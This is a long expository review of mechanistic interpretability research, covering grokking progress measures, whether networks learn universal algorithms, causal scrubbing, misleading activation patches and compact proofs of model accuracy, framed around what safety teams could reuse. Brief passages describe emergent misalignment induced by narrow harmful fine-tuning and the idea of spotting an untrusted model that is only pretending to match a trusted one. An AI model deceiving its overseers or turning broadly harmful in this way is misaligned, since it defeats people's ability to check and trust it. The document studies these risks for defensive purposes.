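Even someone who knew the right frequencies would not have known how far the restricted loss must fall before accuracy jumps. Nanda and colleagues write that they "lack a general notion of criticality" that would let them predict the timing, and they leave this to future work. They showed that a jump can have a smooth cause, but they did not forecast one.

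In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) tried measures that do not require knowing the network's full algorithm. They trained one-layer transformers on subtraction, multiplication and various polynomials modulo 97, usually with 30 percent of the possible input pairs. Their first measure, Fourier Frequency Density, is the share of sine and cosine components that are more than half as strong as the strongest one. It is low when a few frequencies dominate. The second, Fourier Coefficient Ratio, is calculated by dividing the weaker of the sine and cosine components at each frequency by the stronger, then averaging the results. It is low when the network relies more on one kind of wave than the other.

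The two measures apply to more operations than restricted loss does, but which one is informative depends on the operation. For addition and subtraction, the density falls and the ratio stays high. For multiplication, the network uses all frequencies, so the density stays at its maximum as the network learns and only the ratio falls. For ab + b, which combines multiplication and addition, both measures fall.

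The measures do not give more warning either. To forecast a change in performance, a measure has to move before performance does, but Furuta and colleagues report that the turning points of these measures almost coincide with the point where accuracy levels off. The measures do help to separate success from failure, since the density did not move in a network that never generalized on a² + ab + b². Furuta and colleagues also caution that grokking may not share its underlying dynamics with ordinary machine learning.

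Other researchers have tried to predict grokking without looking for an algorithm in the network. Notsawo and colleagues reported in 2023 that oscillations in the loss early in training predict whether a network will grok later. This would give early warning and take little compute. But Varma and colleagues saw neither oscillations nor slingshots in most of their experiments, and their networks still grokked, so the absence of oscillations doesn't rule out grokking.

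In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) study how model size affects grokking, which is closer to the reward-hacking example. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on division modulo various primes and measured two times separately. The memorization time is how long a model takes to fit random answers with the same information content as the training set. The generalization time is how long it takes to reach 99 percent accuracy on unseen divisions.

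One might expect grokking to begin as soon as a model has room to memorize its training set. Song and Ye estimate that their models can store about 0.785 bits per parameter. Half of all divisions modulo 113 come to about 43,000 bits, so a model with some 55,000 parameters should have enough room. Yet models with more than enough capacity still generalized immediately, without memorizing first. Larger models memorize faster, and the time depends on f, the fraction of a model's capacity that the data would fill:

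memorization time ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.11 f) epochs

By this formula, a model needs about 3,100 epochs to memorize data that would fill half its capacity, and about 37 if the data would fill a tenth. The time to generalize falls less steeply with size, so above a certain size models memorize faster than they generalize. Near that size, with a systematic offset, models begin to grok in all ten of their training runs.

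Song and Ye fitted their formulas on primes up to 139 and extrapolated. The formulas implied that no model of any size would grok consistently for primes above about 168. At 197 and 199, no size they tried grokked in all ten runs. The forecast was based on timing measurements and required no knowledge of the algorithm. However, the generalization times came from models that had already learned to divide, and such times can't be measured for an ability that no model has yet shown.

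### Abrupt changes in language models

Grokking is a poor model of how large language models learn, because it needs many passes over a small training set and language models see most of their text only about once. But Nanda and colleagues found that a network can improve suddenly without repeated data. They gave a one-layer transformer fresh pairs of five-digit numbers at every step, so that it had nothing to memorize. Its loss on each digit of the answer still fell abruptly, at different times for different digits. One of these drops, around step 270, doesn't show up in the average loss because it overlaps with another. When they restricted the network to 700 examples, it grokked.

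The example suggests that a language model's smooth overall loss could hide many sudden changes in particular skills. Nanda and colleagues speculate that the changes are sudden because circuits have several parts that are useless alone. While every part is weak, improving one hardly lowers the loss. As the parts improve, each makes the others more useful, and learning speeds up.

The best-known case in real language models is the formation of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated text. If "Dursley" appeared earlier and the model has just read the first part of the name again, an induction head looks up what followed last time and predicts it again. It depends on a head in an earlier layer that records at each token which token came before it. Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that, in models of up to 13 billion parameters, induction heads form within a narrow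 window of training and the models abruptly get better at using earlier text to predict what comes next.

Here researchers used an account of a mechanism in small models to explain a change in much larger ones. Nanda and colleagues cite this work as a precedent for progress measures when nobody understands the whole model. But the researchers were explaining a change that had already happened, and the skill was a basic one that they could describe exactly.

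Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for delayed generalization, or grokking, in OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its subnetworks for each input. At ten evenly spaced checkpoints from its training, they measured the loss on samples of the training text, then lightly fine-tuned the model so that it could take tests in mathematics, code, common sense and a scientific domain. Test scores began to rise steadily only after the loss on related training text had settled, and the delay was longer for harder material. This happened at different times for different subjects, so the model as a whole had no single moment of grokking.

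They then tracked the path that each text takes through the experts, using two measures. The first is the distance between two texts' paths, counted as the number of edits that would turn one into the other. The second is how consistent a single text's path is from layer to layer. After the model had memorized the texts, their paths became more alike and more consistent. Across the four subjects, the correlation with test accuracy ranged from −0.93 to −0.98 for distance, from 0.92 to 0.99 for consistency, and from −0.07 to 0.79 for training loss.

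Li and colleagues present the measures as a nearly free way to monitor generalization during training. They are generic statistics about routing and do not depend on knowing how the model solves a mathematics problem. The correlations are less impressive as evidence of forecasting than their size suggests, for three reasons:

- Li and colleagues calculated them only from checkpoints after accuracy had begun its sustained rise. They show that routing and accuracy change together during the rise, not that routing gives notice of it.
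- Ten checkpoints at most is very few, and any two quantities that drift steadily during training will correlate strongly.
- They concentrated on test questions that the model eventually got right, so their results give little idea of how often routing changes in the same way without a new ability following.

A single measurement of the distance between the paths can also be misleading, because a small distance may mean either that the model has learned something general or that it has hardly learned anything. The paths are nearly identical at the start of training, move apart as the model memorizes, and converge again later.

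The local learning coefficient, another generic measure, comes from singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics. It estimates the complexity of a network's current solution from how quickly the loss rises when the weights change slightly. Researchers in developmental interpretability track this number through training and treat its turns and plateaus as boundaries between stages. A turn can reveal a change they did not expect, but they still have to find out what the model has learned and whether it is dangerous.

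*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, describes the abrupt change closest to the original safety concern. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on narrowly harmful material, such as bad medical advice, begins to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Turner and colleagues produced this effect in a 14-billion-parameter model with a very small set of added weights, which write a single direction into the model's activity. During training this direction rotated abruptly, and the rotation corresponded to a sudden change in the model's behavior. The direction's angle is again a generic measure, since anyone can track it without knowing what the direction does. They used it to locate a transition in a model they were deliberately misaligning. Neither they nor the other researchers above used an internal measure to forecast a dangerous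 ability that had not yet appeared.

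## Whether different networks learn the same algorithm

Measures like restricted loss and probes for deception take a lot of work to build, and laboratories release new models every few months. If a new model solves a problem in the same way as the old one, a safety team can reuse its explanation of the old model after a quick check. Otherwise the team has to start again, and a detector that worked on the old model may fail on the new one without anyone noticing.

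The optimistic view, called the universality hypothesis, is that different networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguish two versions. Strong universality means that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways, while weak universality means that models share underlying principles but each implements them somewhat arbitrarily. They argue that if universality fails, researchers should spend less effort on small networks and more on automated methods that work directly on large models.

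### Groups and representations

Chughtai and colleagues tested the hypothesis on a family of related tasks, which they created by generalizing modular addition to other groups. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements into an element of the set. One element, the identity, leaves every element it is combined with unchanged, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The whole numbers from 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113.

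The six ways of rearranging three objects form another group, in which combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. If the objects are at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each rearrangement leaves the triangle alone, turns it by a third or two thirds of a full turn, or flips it over one of three axes. Each of these movements has its own 2 × 2 matrix, and multiplying two of the matrices gives the matrix of the combined movement.

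Mathematicians call such a translation of group elements into matrices a representation, and write ρ(a) for the matrix of a. A group can have several representations. A simpler one for the triangle assigns 1 to the three movements without a flip and −1 to the three flips. This works because two flips in a row amount to a turn. Every finite group has a limited list of irreducible representations, which cannot be split into smaller ones.

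The trace of a matrix is the sum of the numbers on its diagonal. For the triangle's 2 × 2 matrices it is 2 for the identity, −1 for the two turns and 0 for the flips. This gives a test of whether c is the result of combining a and b:

score(c) = trace of ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹)

If c is the right answer, the three movements cancel out and the score is 2. Every other c scores 0 or −1.

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks combine two group elements, a and b, by multiplying matrices that represent them. The embedding stores the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), the MLP multiplies them, and the unembedding computes the trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹ for every candidate answer c. The trace is largest when c is correct. In modular addition, ρ(a) is a rotation by the angle w_k a, and the trace is 2 cos(w_k(a + b − c)). The algorithm Nanda and colleagues had found is therefore a special case, in which each frequency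 corresponds to an irreducible representation.

### What recurred and what varied

Chughtai and colleagues' main network had one hidden layer of 128 neurons and learned to combine the 120 rearrangements, or permutations, of five objects. It relied on the sign representation, which works like the 1 and −1 above, and the four-dimensional "standard" representation. The scores that the formula predicts for these two representations accounted for 84.8 percent of the variance in the logits. The researchers assigned seven neurons to the sign representation and 119 to the standard one; the other two never fired. When they deleted the part of the neurons' activity that matched the product matrix in the standard representation, the loss rose from 0.0000024 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

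They then trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups, four times each, and found signs of the same algorithm in all of them. However, 50 networks trained on permutations of five objects, differing only in random seed, did not all learn the same representations. Most used two, usually sign and standard, but some used more. The order of learning also varied, although sign consistently came first. Transformers used fewer representations than MLPs despite having more parameters.

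Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the evidence favored weak universality and counted against the strong version. They wrote that reverse-engineering a behavior in one network is not enough to understand that behavior in networks generally. They still hoped for a "periodic table" of features, with each network using its own subset.

### Two readings of the same networks

Their case for weak universality depends on having identified the algorithm correctly. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up for permutations of five and six objects and reached a different conclusion.

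They noticed that the input to almost every neuron took only a few distinct values, and that these values matched a way of sorting permutations into classes called cosets. In the triangle example, the six rearrangements form three cosets: two leave object 3 where it is, two move it to the first place and two move it to the second. With five objects, sorting by the position of one object gives five cosets of 24 permutations each.

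A typical neuron adds a number for the first permutation to a number for the second. Each number is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on the permutation's coset. The two numbers cancel if and only if the combined permutation puts a certain object in a certain place. If the sum is positive, the neuron fires, which rules out that placement. ReLU discards negative sums, so other neurons with the signs reversed cover those cases. Knowing which of the 25 combinations of object and place hold is enough to identify the permutation. On this account, the network finds the permutation by elimination and multiplies no matrices, except in the trivial case of the sign representation.

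Stander and colleagues tested the coset account on 128 networks. Accuracy was 100 percent when they reversed the sign of both inputs and 0 when they reversed only one, as expected if the networks rely on cancellation. They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which keeps the information in negative sums. The networks had not trained with this function, yet their average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The researchers call this "a very strange property" that the matrix account does not predict. They also argue that the coset account explains most of the evidence for the matrix account. For example, they say the logits correlate with the trace because both reflect how many cosets the candidate shares with the right answer.

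In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both teams had described real properties of the neurons but missed how the neurons work together. In the triangle example, three arrows run from the center to the corners, and each of the six matrices rearranges them. If a neuron's input measures how far one arrow, after the movement, points in some fixed direction, it depends only on which corner the arrow lands on, so it is the same for every member of a coset. It also comes entirely from the matrices of one representation. Wu and colleagues proved that any input with both properties must have this form. For five objects, the standard representation has five such arrows in four dimensions.

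This explained why the networks trained by Chughtai and colleagues learned the standard representation far more often than another of the same dimension. A complete circuit needs one neuron for each pair of arrows. The standard representation has five arrows and needs 25 neurons, while the other has at least ten and needs at least 100.

Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their 100 networks, although all 100 showed both properties. They tested each explanation by trying to prove a minimum accuracy from it. With their own explanation, they could prove an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 of the networks, and with the coset explanation they could prove nothing useful for any of them. They caution that a failed proof is not strong evidence against an explanation, because the method of turning the explanation into a proof may be too pessimistic. They also repeated Stander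 and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not be using the coset method, and the results went in the same direction. An intervention can therefore have the effect an explanation predicts even when that explanation is wrong.

All three teams studied a task with a known algorithm. Deception has no known algorithm, so a team comparing how two language models deceive could even more easily mistake two descriptions of one mechanism for two mechanisms, or mistake two mechanisms for one.

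### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks trained on modular addition can differ in how they compute the answer, not only in how researchers describe the computation. They trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, one with normal attention and one with constant attention, which gives every position the same weight whatever the input. Both placed the numbers on circles and reached 100 percent accuracy.

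The network with normal attention used the rotation algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The Clock relies on attention to multiply the coordinates of the two numbers.

With constant attention, the network used a method called the Pizza algorithm. It also starts with two points on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 5 and the midpoint of 2 and 4 both lie toward 3 o'clock, while the midpoint of 8 and 10 lies toward 9 o'clock. All three pairs add up to 6 modulo 12, and all three midpoints lie on one line through the center. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can get the answer by finding which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in.

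Finding the line requires absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. If t is the angle of the midpoint, then

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

Doubling the midpoint's angle gives the angle of the sum, and midpoints in opposite directions give the same result. Trained networks use a more complicated version of this step.

The method works poorly for numbers that are opposite or nearly opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the center, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish the two answers, 8 and 10. A circle of 59 numbers has no exact opposites, but nearly opposite pairs still give a weak signal. The network makes up for this by using several circles, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, this network answered 32.8 percent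 of the sums correctly.

The weakness also shows up in the scores. For one frequency, the logits for a candidate c are

Clock: cos(w_k(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| × cos(w_k(a + b − c))

In the Pizza formula, the logit of the correct answer depends on how far apart a and b are. Zhong and colleagues measured this with "distance irrelevance", which is near 0 if the distance between a and b explains the variation in that logit. It was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the one with normal attention. They also checked whether small changes to a and b affect the logits in the same way, as they should if the network averages the two inputs. The similarity was 99 percent with constant attention and 33 percent with normal attention.

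To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, the researchers blended constant and normal attention in varying proportions. Networks with mostly constant attention learned the Pizza and those with mostly normal attention learned the Clock, with a fairly sharp switch between the two. Wider networks needed a larger share of normal attention to learn the Clock. Some networks near the boundary may combine the two algorithms, with different circles working in different ways.

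These results cover only networks whose embeddings form clean circles. Among the transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect accuracy, only 34 percent of those with one layer met their strict standard for such circles, and at most 12 percent of those with two to four layers did. In some of the rest, the embeddings lay along a line or a three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues left analyzing these networks to future work.

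### The case for a common core

Despite this variety, researchers have repeatedly found waves in trained networks. Rangamani (2025) found the rotation algorithm in a recurrent network, an older design that reads its input one token at a time and has no attention (*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*). The network used six frequencies for addition modulo 113, and other runs used six to eight.

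Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, explain why waves are so common. The margin of a network is the gap between the right answer's logit and the best wrong one, measured on the input where the gap is smallest:

margin = min over (a, b) of [logit(a + b) − highest other logit]

Larger weights can always widen the margin, so a fair comparison keeps the total weight size fixed. An earlier theorem shows that, under very weak weight decay, the best solutions approach the largest possible margin. Morwani and colleagues worked out these maximum-margin solutions for networks with one hidden layer that square their neurons' inputs. Every neuron has a single frequency, and every possible frequency appears in at least one neuron. They proved the same for permutations of up to five objects, with representations in place of frequencies. Other solutions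 also get every sum right, but with a smaller margin.

The networks are alike in their building blocks. The theorem correctly identifies these building blocks even for many networks that don't meet its assumptions, but it predicts that networks use more of them than they do. Nanda and colleagues' transformer used five of its 56 frequencies, and most of Chughtai and colleagues' permutation networks used two representations. The proof also relies on an unusual measure of weight size.

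McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, help to explain the discrepancy. In their experiments, networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding used every frequency. Adding either an embedding or a second layer reduced the number to a handful, though the researchers do not know why.

McCracken and colleagues also argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one procedure, modeled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets one find a number modulo 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number is 10. Each remainder narrows the answer down to a coset, the set of numbers that share that remainder, and only one number is in both cosets. A prime modulus such as 59 has no such cosets, so they substitute "approximate cosets",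 which are sets of numbers close together on a neuron's circle. A neuron fires for one such set, and neurons with other frequencies narrow the answer down further.

They calculated how many frequencies this takes. With m frequencies chosen at random, every wrong answer modulo n trails the right one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ (here a probability, not a representation), if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

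For n = 113, a probability of 90 percent and δ = 0.1, six frequencies are enough. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of n, and the trained networks followed that pattern. McCracken and colleagues also replaced neurons with fitted waves in networks of one to four layers, across many training settings, and the networks usually stayed accurate.

On this account, the networks share a template, which they compare to a standard search procedure that programmers can write with different data structures. From the template, a researcher can expect a few frequencies and overlapping sets of nearby numbers, but can't predict which frequencies the network will use or whether it will multiply or average. They conjecture that the template extends to all groups, and for permutations they rely on Stander and colleagues' interpretation.

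*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) compares networks without assuming in advance which algorithm they learned. Its method finds the directions in a model's activity that both vary strongly and influence the output. A small set of these directions counts as a core if the model can do the task using only that set and fails without it. In three small transformers trained on the same random process, each core had three dimensions out of 64. The cores were at nearly right angles to one another but carried almost exactly the same information after a change of coordinates.

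For addition modulo 53, Schiffman fitted a matrix to the way each core changes when one input increases by 1. Once the networks had grokked, the matrices described rotations, though at different frequencies in each run. As weight decay continued, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50, and the networks used nearly all 26 possible frequencies. This result is closer to what Morwani and colleagues predicted, and it complicates the earlier observation that weight decay favors few frequencies.

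Schiffman also tested six language models, from the smallest GPT-2 to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. Each model had a one-dimensional core in its later layers for choosing between singular and plural verbs. Reversing this core after "The key next to the cabinets" cut the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Positions along the core's axis correlated between model families at 0.62 to 0.94. These axes largely coincide with ordinary steering vectors, so for this task the new method helps more with comparing models than with controlling them.

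A second task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". All six models used two linked cores, one at the repeated name and one at the last word. Schiffman aligned two models' activity, then took the matrix that links the cores in one model and applied it in the other. On average, this matrix predicted 60 percent of the change in the second core when the first was swapped, compared with 77 percent for the model's own matrix. On this task, the models share the information and how it changes from one step to the next, up to a change of coordinates.

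### What a safety team could reuse

A team that has fully explained one network that adds modulo 113 can reuse the Fourier transform, the formula for the logits and the list of ablations on another network of the same design, but it has to find the frequencies again. If the new network has constant attention, the formula is also wrong, but a team that accepted a rough fit would think it had confirmed the old explanation. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in their Pizza network, the Clock formula still explained about 75 percent of the variance in the logits, compared with 99 percent for the correct formula.

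For language models, the evidence supports reusing prompts, extraction procedures and tests on a new model. A team cannot simply copy a probe's weights or a steering vector, because even networks of identical design can store the same information in nearly perpendicular directions. The team has to find the direction again or align the two models, and then repeat the ablations. This is easy for grammatical number, since anyone can write labelled examples, but deception lacks reliable labels, so each new check is as hard as the first. Schiffman's transferred matrix suggests that aligning the models could save some of this work, but Schiffman leaves safety-critical behavior to future research.

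Further training of the same model can also make an old result out of date. As the cores in Schiffman's addition networks grew, the number of dimensions needed to add stayed about the same, but the number that had to be removed to stop the network from adding rose sharply. If someone had located the ability just after grokking and later removed only the dimensions identified then, the network could probably still have added.

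## Testing and proving an explanation of a network

The interventions on the permutation networks showed that an explanation can pass a sensible check and still be wrong. Nanda and colleagues designed their ablations by hand for one small network. A safety team that relied on explanations of many models would need a standard test, preferably one that doesn't depend on the judgment of whoever proposed the explanation.

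### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes a way to test an explanation of a network. Researchers first state which parts of the network carry which information. They then swap internal activity between inputs in every way that should make no difference if their explanation is right, and measure how well the network still performs.

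Suppose a network receives three numbers and should answer yes if the first or the second is greater than 3. Researchers think that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two results, and part C is irrelevant. If they are right, A should give the same signal on the input (5, 6, 7) as on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. The researchers can test this by running the network on (5, 6, 7) and replacing A's activity with its activity from (8, 0, 4). They can also replace B's activity with its activity from any input whose second number is greater than 3, and C's with its activity from any input. The full procedure works backward from the output, makes all the permitted swaps at once, and repeats them with new random choices. If the network relies on something the researchers left out, the swaps scramble it and the error normally rises.

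Redwood replaces a part's activity with activity from other inputs because the older kinds of ablation test a slightly different claim. The researchers want to know whether the part carries relevant information, not whether the network can work without it. Setting a part's activity to zero or to its average can put the network into a state it never normally enters. It also removes all variation in that activity, including variation that disturbs the network's other parts.

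The result is a single score, where 100 percent means the network performs as well as before and 0 percent means it does no better than with shuffled labels. Redwood tried the test on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. An explanation with three claims about its attention heads scored 72 percent, while versions that left out one of the more detailed claims scored 84 and 88 percent. In a two-layer model, the standard account of induction heads recovered only 35 percent of performance, and Redwood had to add several more pathways to reach 86 percent.

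It is unclear how good such a score is. A few months later, a member of the team wrote that they had thought they knew how to interpret the numbers but were "pretty confused about this". An explanation that recovers 80 percent might omit only minor details or the one mechanism an auditor is looking for.

The test can also pass a wrong explanation. If two features always occur together in the data, the test cannot distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other. In a dataset where every deceptive answer is also false, a part that detects falsehood would pass as a part that detects deception. The test can also miss circuits that suppress a behavior, because scrambling them may improve the score.

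Redwood hoped to use the method to detect deception without anyone having to understand the explanations. A computer would search for explanations of why a weak, trusted model and a strong, untrusted one behave alike, and differences in the structure of those explanations might reveal that the strong model was only pretending. Partly because of the low scores, the team gave up interpretability research within months. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later called these negative results the project's core contribution and said researchers would do better to judge their tools by performance on practical tasks. He doubts that anyone can produce very faithful explanations of models larger than toys. The outlook is better for toy models, since another researcher in the same discussion reported that the modular-addition explanation "held up quite well" under a homemade version of the test.

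### Misleading patches and rival explanations

Causal scrubbing swaps the activity of whole parts of a network, but researchers often want to patch only one direction within a part's activity, such as the one they think stores a carried 1. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can change the output exactly as expected even when the network does not normally use that direction.

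A made-up case with two numbers shows how. Suppose the first number is 1 when a sum carries and −1 when it doesn't, but no later part of the network reads it. The second number affects the answer but is 0 on every ordinary input. A researcher patches along the diagonal, the direction in which both numbers rise together. The activity is (1, 0) in the run with a carry and (−1, 0) in the run without one:

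(1, 0) − (0.5, 0.5) + (−0.5, −0.5) = (0, −1)

The patch changes the second number from 0 to −1, which changes the answer. The researcher concludes that the diagonal stores the carry, but the patch has switched on what Makelov and colleagues call a dormant parallel pathway. They argue that researchers need further evidence before trusting this kind of patching, though they do not reject it. In this example, it would be enough to notice that the second number never varies on ordinary inputs.

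Even a flawless experiment may not rule out all but one explanation of a network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept the networks small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation. More than one circuit could reproduce a network's behavior, and a single circuit could have more than one interpretation. Several algorithms passed the causal tests on the same network, and one algorithm could match several subspaces of its activity. In a language model, nobody could list the alternatives, so a researcher who finds one explanation that passes cannot know how many others would.

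This matters less if all the surviving explanations predict the same behavior on every input. A safety team might not care which one is correct, provided it can be sure what the network will do.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

One way to be sure of a network's performance is to run it on every possible input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether an explanation of the network could give a similar guarantee with far less computation.

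"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 transformers trained to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. On average, they give the right answer for 99.92 percent of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

Each network's attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to into the output. A number gets about 3.4 times the attention weight of the number one below it, so 60 gets over 200,000 times the weight of 50. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does the path that carries the last number to the output without passing through the head.

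Gross and colleagues wanted to prove statements of the form

accuracy ≥ b

Researchers wrote programs that calculate a number b from a network's weights, and proved that b is never higher than the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights. If the explanation behind a program is wrong, this guarantee still holds, but b will probably be far below the true accuracy. A program that always returns zero also meets the guarantee, but it is useless. The researchers therefore judge a proof by its tightness, meaning how close b is to the true accuracy, and by its length, which they measure by the number of operations the program needs.

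The first shortcut Gross and colleagues use reduces the number of inputs to check. Because the head outputs a weighted average, they could prove that the network must get the input 12, 60, 35, 7 right if it gets certain simpler inputs right. These also have 60 as the largest number and 7 at the end, but contain at most one other number, as in 12, 60, 12, 7 or 35, 60, 35, 7. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. They also assume the worst case for the small effects of position, so they don't have to check every order separately.

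Shorter proofs use more of the explanation. Numbers far below the largest get almost no attention, so a program can treat them as a group and assume that the head copies the most harmful thing it could from any of them. Gross and colleagues compare this to ablation. Ordinary ablation gives the unexplained parts of a network neutral or typical values, but here the program assumes the worst possible values.

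The table shows some of the 102 strategies they tried, with costs rounded to powers of two.

| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Simpler inputs only (cubic) | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Group small numbers (subcubic) | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention scores and the direct path | 2²¹ (2 million) | 61.0% |
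| Fastest-scaling version (quadratic) | 2²¹ (2 million) | 28.3% |

The cubic proof is a very good trade-off, since it needs about four million times fewer operations than checking every input and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The guarantee weakens quickly in the proofs that follow. The last three proofs need about the same number of operations here, but that number would grow at a different rate for each proof in larger networks.

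Some of the lost accuracy comes from how the researchers write the proof. If a program finds the worst case for each of two terms separately, it may combine cases that can't occur together, such as one where the last number is 3 and another where it is 40. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by splitting off the average of a term that barely varies. Without this step, the 70.2 percent guarantee falls to 34.9 percent.

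The rest depends on how well the explanation fits. In the table of attention scores, one pattern, the preference for larger numbers, is about 620 times as strong as the next. Several proofs keep only this pattern and use the worst case for everything else. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be tighter for networks where the pattern was more dominant. The relationship was rough, but it supports using tightness to grade an explanation. However, the researchers learned little new about the networks from the proofs, and they could not find a much shorter way to verify the copying step.

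### What proofs revealed about addition and permutations

The MLP is the hardest component to summarize in the modular-addition networks, and the networks that find the largest number don't have one. Yip and colleagues had explained the MLP as a sum of rectangles that approximates an integral, and they used this explanation to calculate a limit on how far the sum could be from the true value. The slope of the curve being integrated is never steeper than 2 per radian, so a narrow rectangle in about the right place has only a small error. The limit holds for every pair of inputs, and calculating it takes one pass through the neurons.

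In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the actual error was 3 to 5 percent of the integral, depending on the frequency, but the proven upper bounds were 48 to 70 percent. These bounds are still informative, since a naive bound is 85 percent, but they are loose, cover only one step, and do not prove that the network adds correctly. Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to a cancellation they don't fully understand, in which errors from too many rectangles in one region partly offset errors from too few in the next.

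Their close look at the MLP also corrected the account of the Pizza algorithm. The networks had constant attention and were supposed to use the Pizza, yet the Clock formula explained 98 percent of the variance in their logits and the Pizza formula only 86 percent. Yip and colleagues found that most neurons carry a weaker second wave at twice their main frequency. It adds a term to the logits proportional to

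−cos(w_k(a − b)) × cos(w_k(a + b − c))

This term helps the right answer most when a and b are opposite each other on the circle, where the Pizza fails. It works against the right answer when a and b are equal, where the Pizza is strongest. The total therefore depends much less on the distance between a and b and looks like the output of a Clock, so a researcher who had only compared formulas with the logits would have identified the wrong algorithm.

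Wu and colleagues proved bounds for whole networks that combine permutations of five objects. Their program builds an idealized network that follows their explanation exactly. Because this network is so symmetrical, running it once is enough to find the right answer's lead over the other answers for all 14,400 pairs of permutations. The program also calculates the largest possible difference between the idealized logits and the real ones. Wherever the lead is greater than this difference, the real network must be right. This method took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.2 seconds for checking every pair.

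The proofs failed for about half of the networks, so Wu and colleagues re-examined the weights and found that 45 of the 100 networks departed from the explanation. In some, the neurons of one circuit did not all measure their arrows against the same fixed direction. These networks also had higher losses and larger weights, as if training had stopped at a poorer solution. In others, neurons for certain pairs of arrows were missing. Checking only the neuron properties that earlier teams had reported would have missed these departures. For the remaining 55 networks, the average guarantee was 91.7 percent.

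### A checked adder in a larger network

In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) studied ordinary addition of numbers with 5 to 15 digits. They call a network "known-good" only if they understand its algorithm and it is almost never wrong. Their target was 99.9999 percent accuracy, or one error in a million. They use "verified" to mean tested with experiments, not formally proved.

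Such high accuracy matters because the hardest sums are rare. A network that writes its answer from left to right must compute whether a carry will arrive from the far right before it writes the first digit. In 555 + 448, the units produce a carry, and the tens and hundreds each add up to 9, so the carry passes through both. An earlier one-layer network handled only carries from the neighboring digit. It reached 99 percent accuracy but gave 901 for 555 + 446. In random five-digit sums, a carry runs from the units through every other place only about once in 22,000 cases. A network that failed only on these sums would still be more than 99.99 percent accurate.

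Quirke and colleagues added many long carries to the training data and found a common algorithm in the accurate networks. For each pair of digits, the network records one of three values:

- 0 if the digits add up to 8 or less, so that no carry is possible
- 1 if they add up to 10 or more, so that a carry is certain
- U if they add up to 9, so that the result depends on the digits to the right

The network then replaces each U with the value from the next place to the right. For 555 + 448, the values are U, U, 1, so both uncertain places become 1.

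A later, expanded version of the paper covers 46 networks, of which 29 made fewer than ten errors in a million test questions. The same set of subtasks appeared in all 27 accurate networks that could add, though different attention heads performed them. In one five-digit network, Quirke and colleagues kept the 48 components they had identified, out of 152, and replaced the activity of the rest. The network retained 94 percent of its accuracy when the replacements were averages, but only 62 percent when they came from other inputs. When they kept 48 randomly chosen components instead, the network retained none of its accuracy. The gap between 94 and 62 percent supports Redwood's warning that using averages can make an explanation look better than it is.

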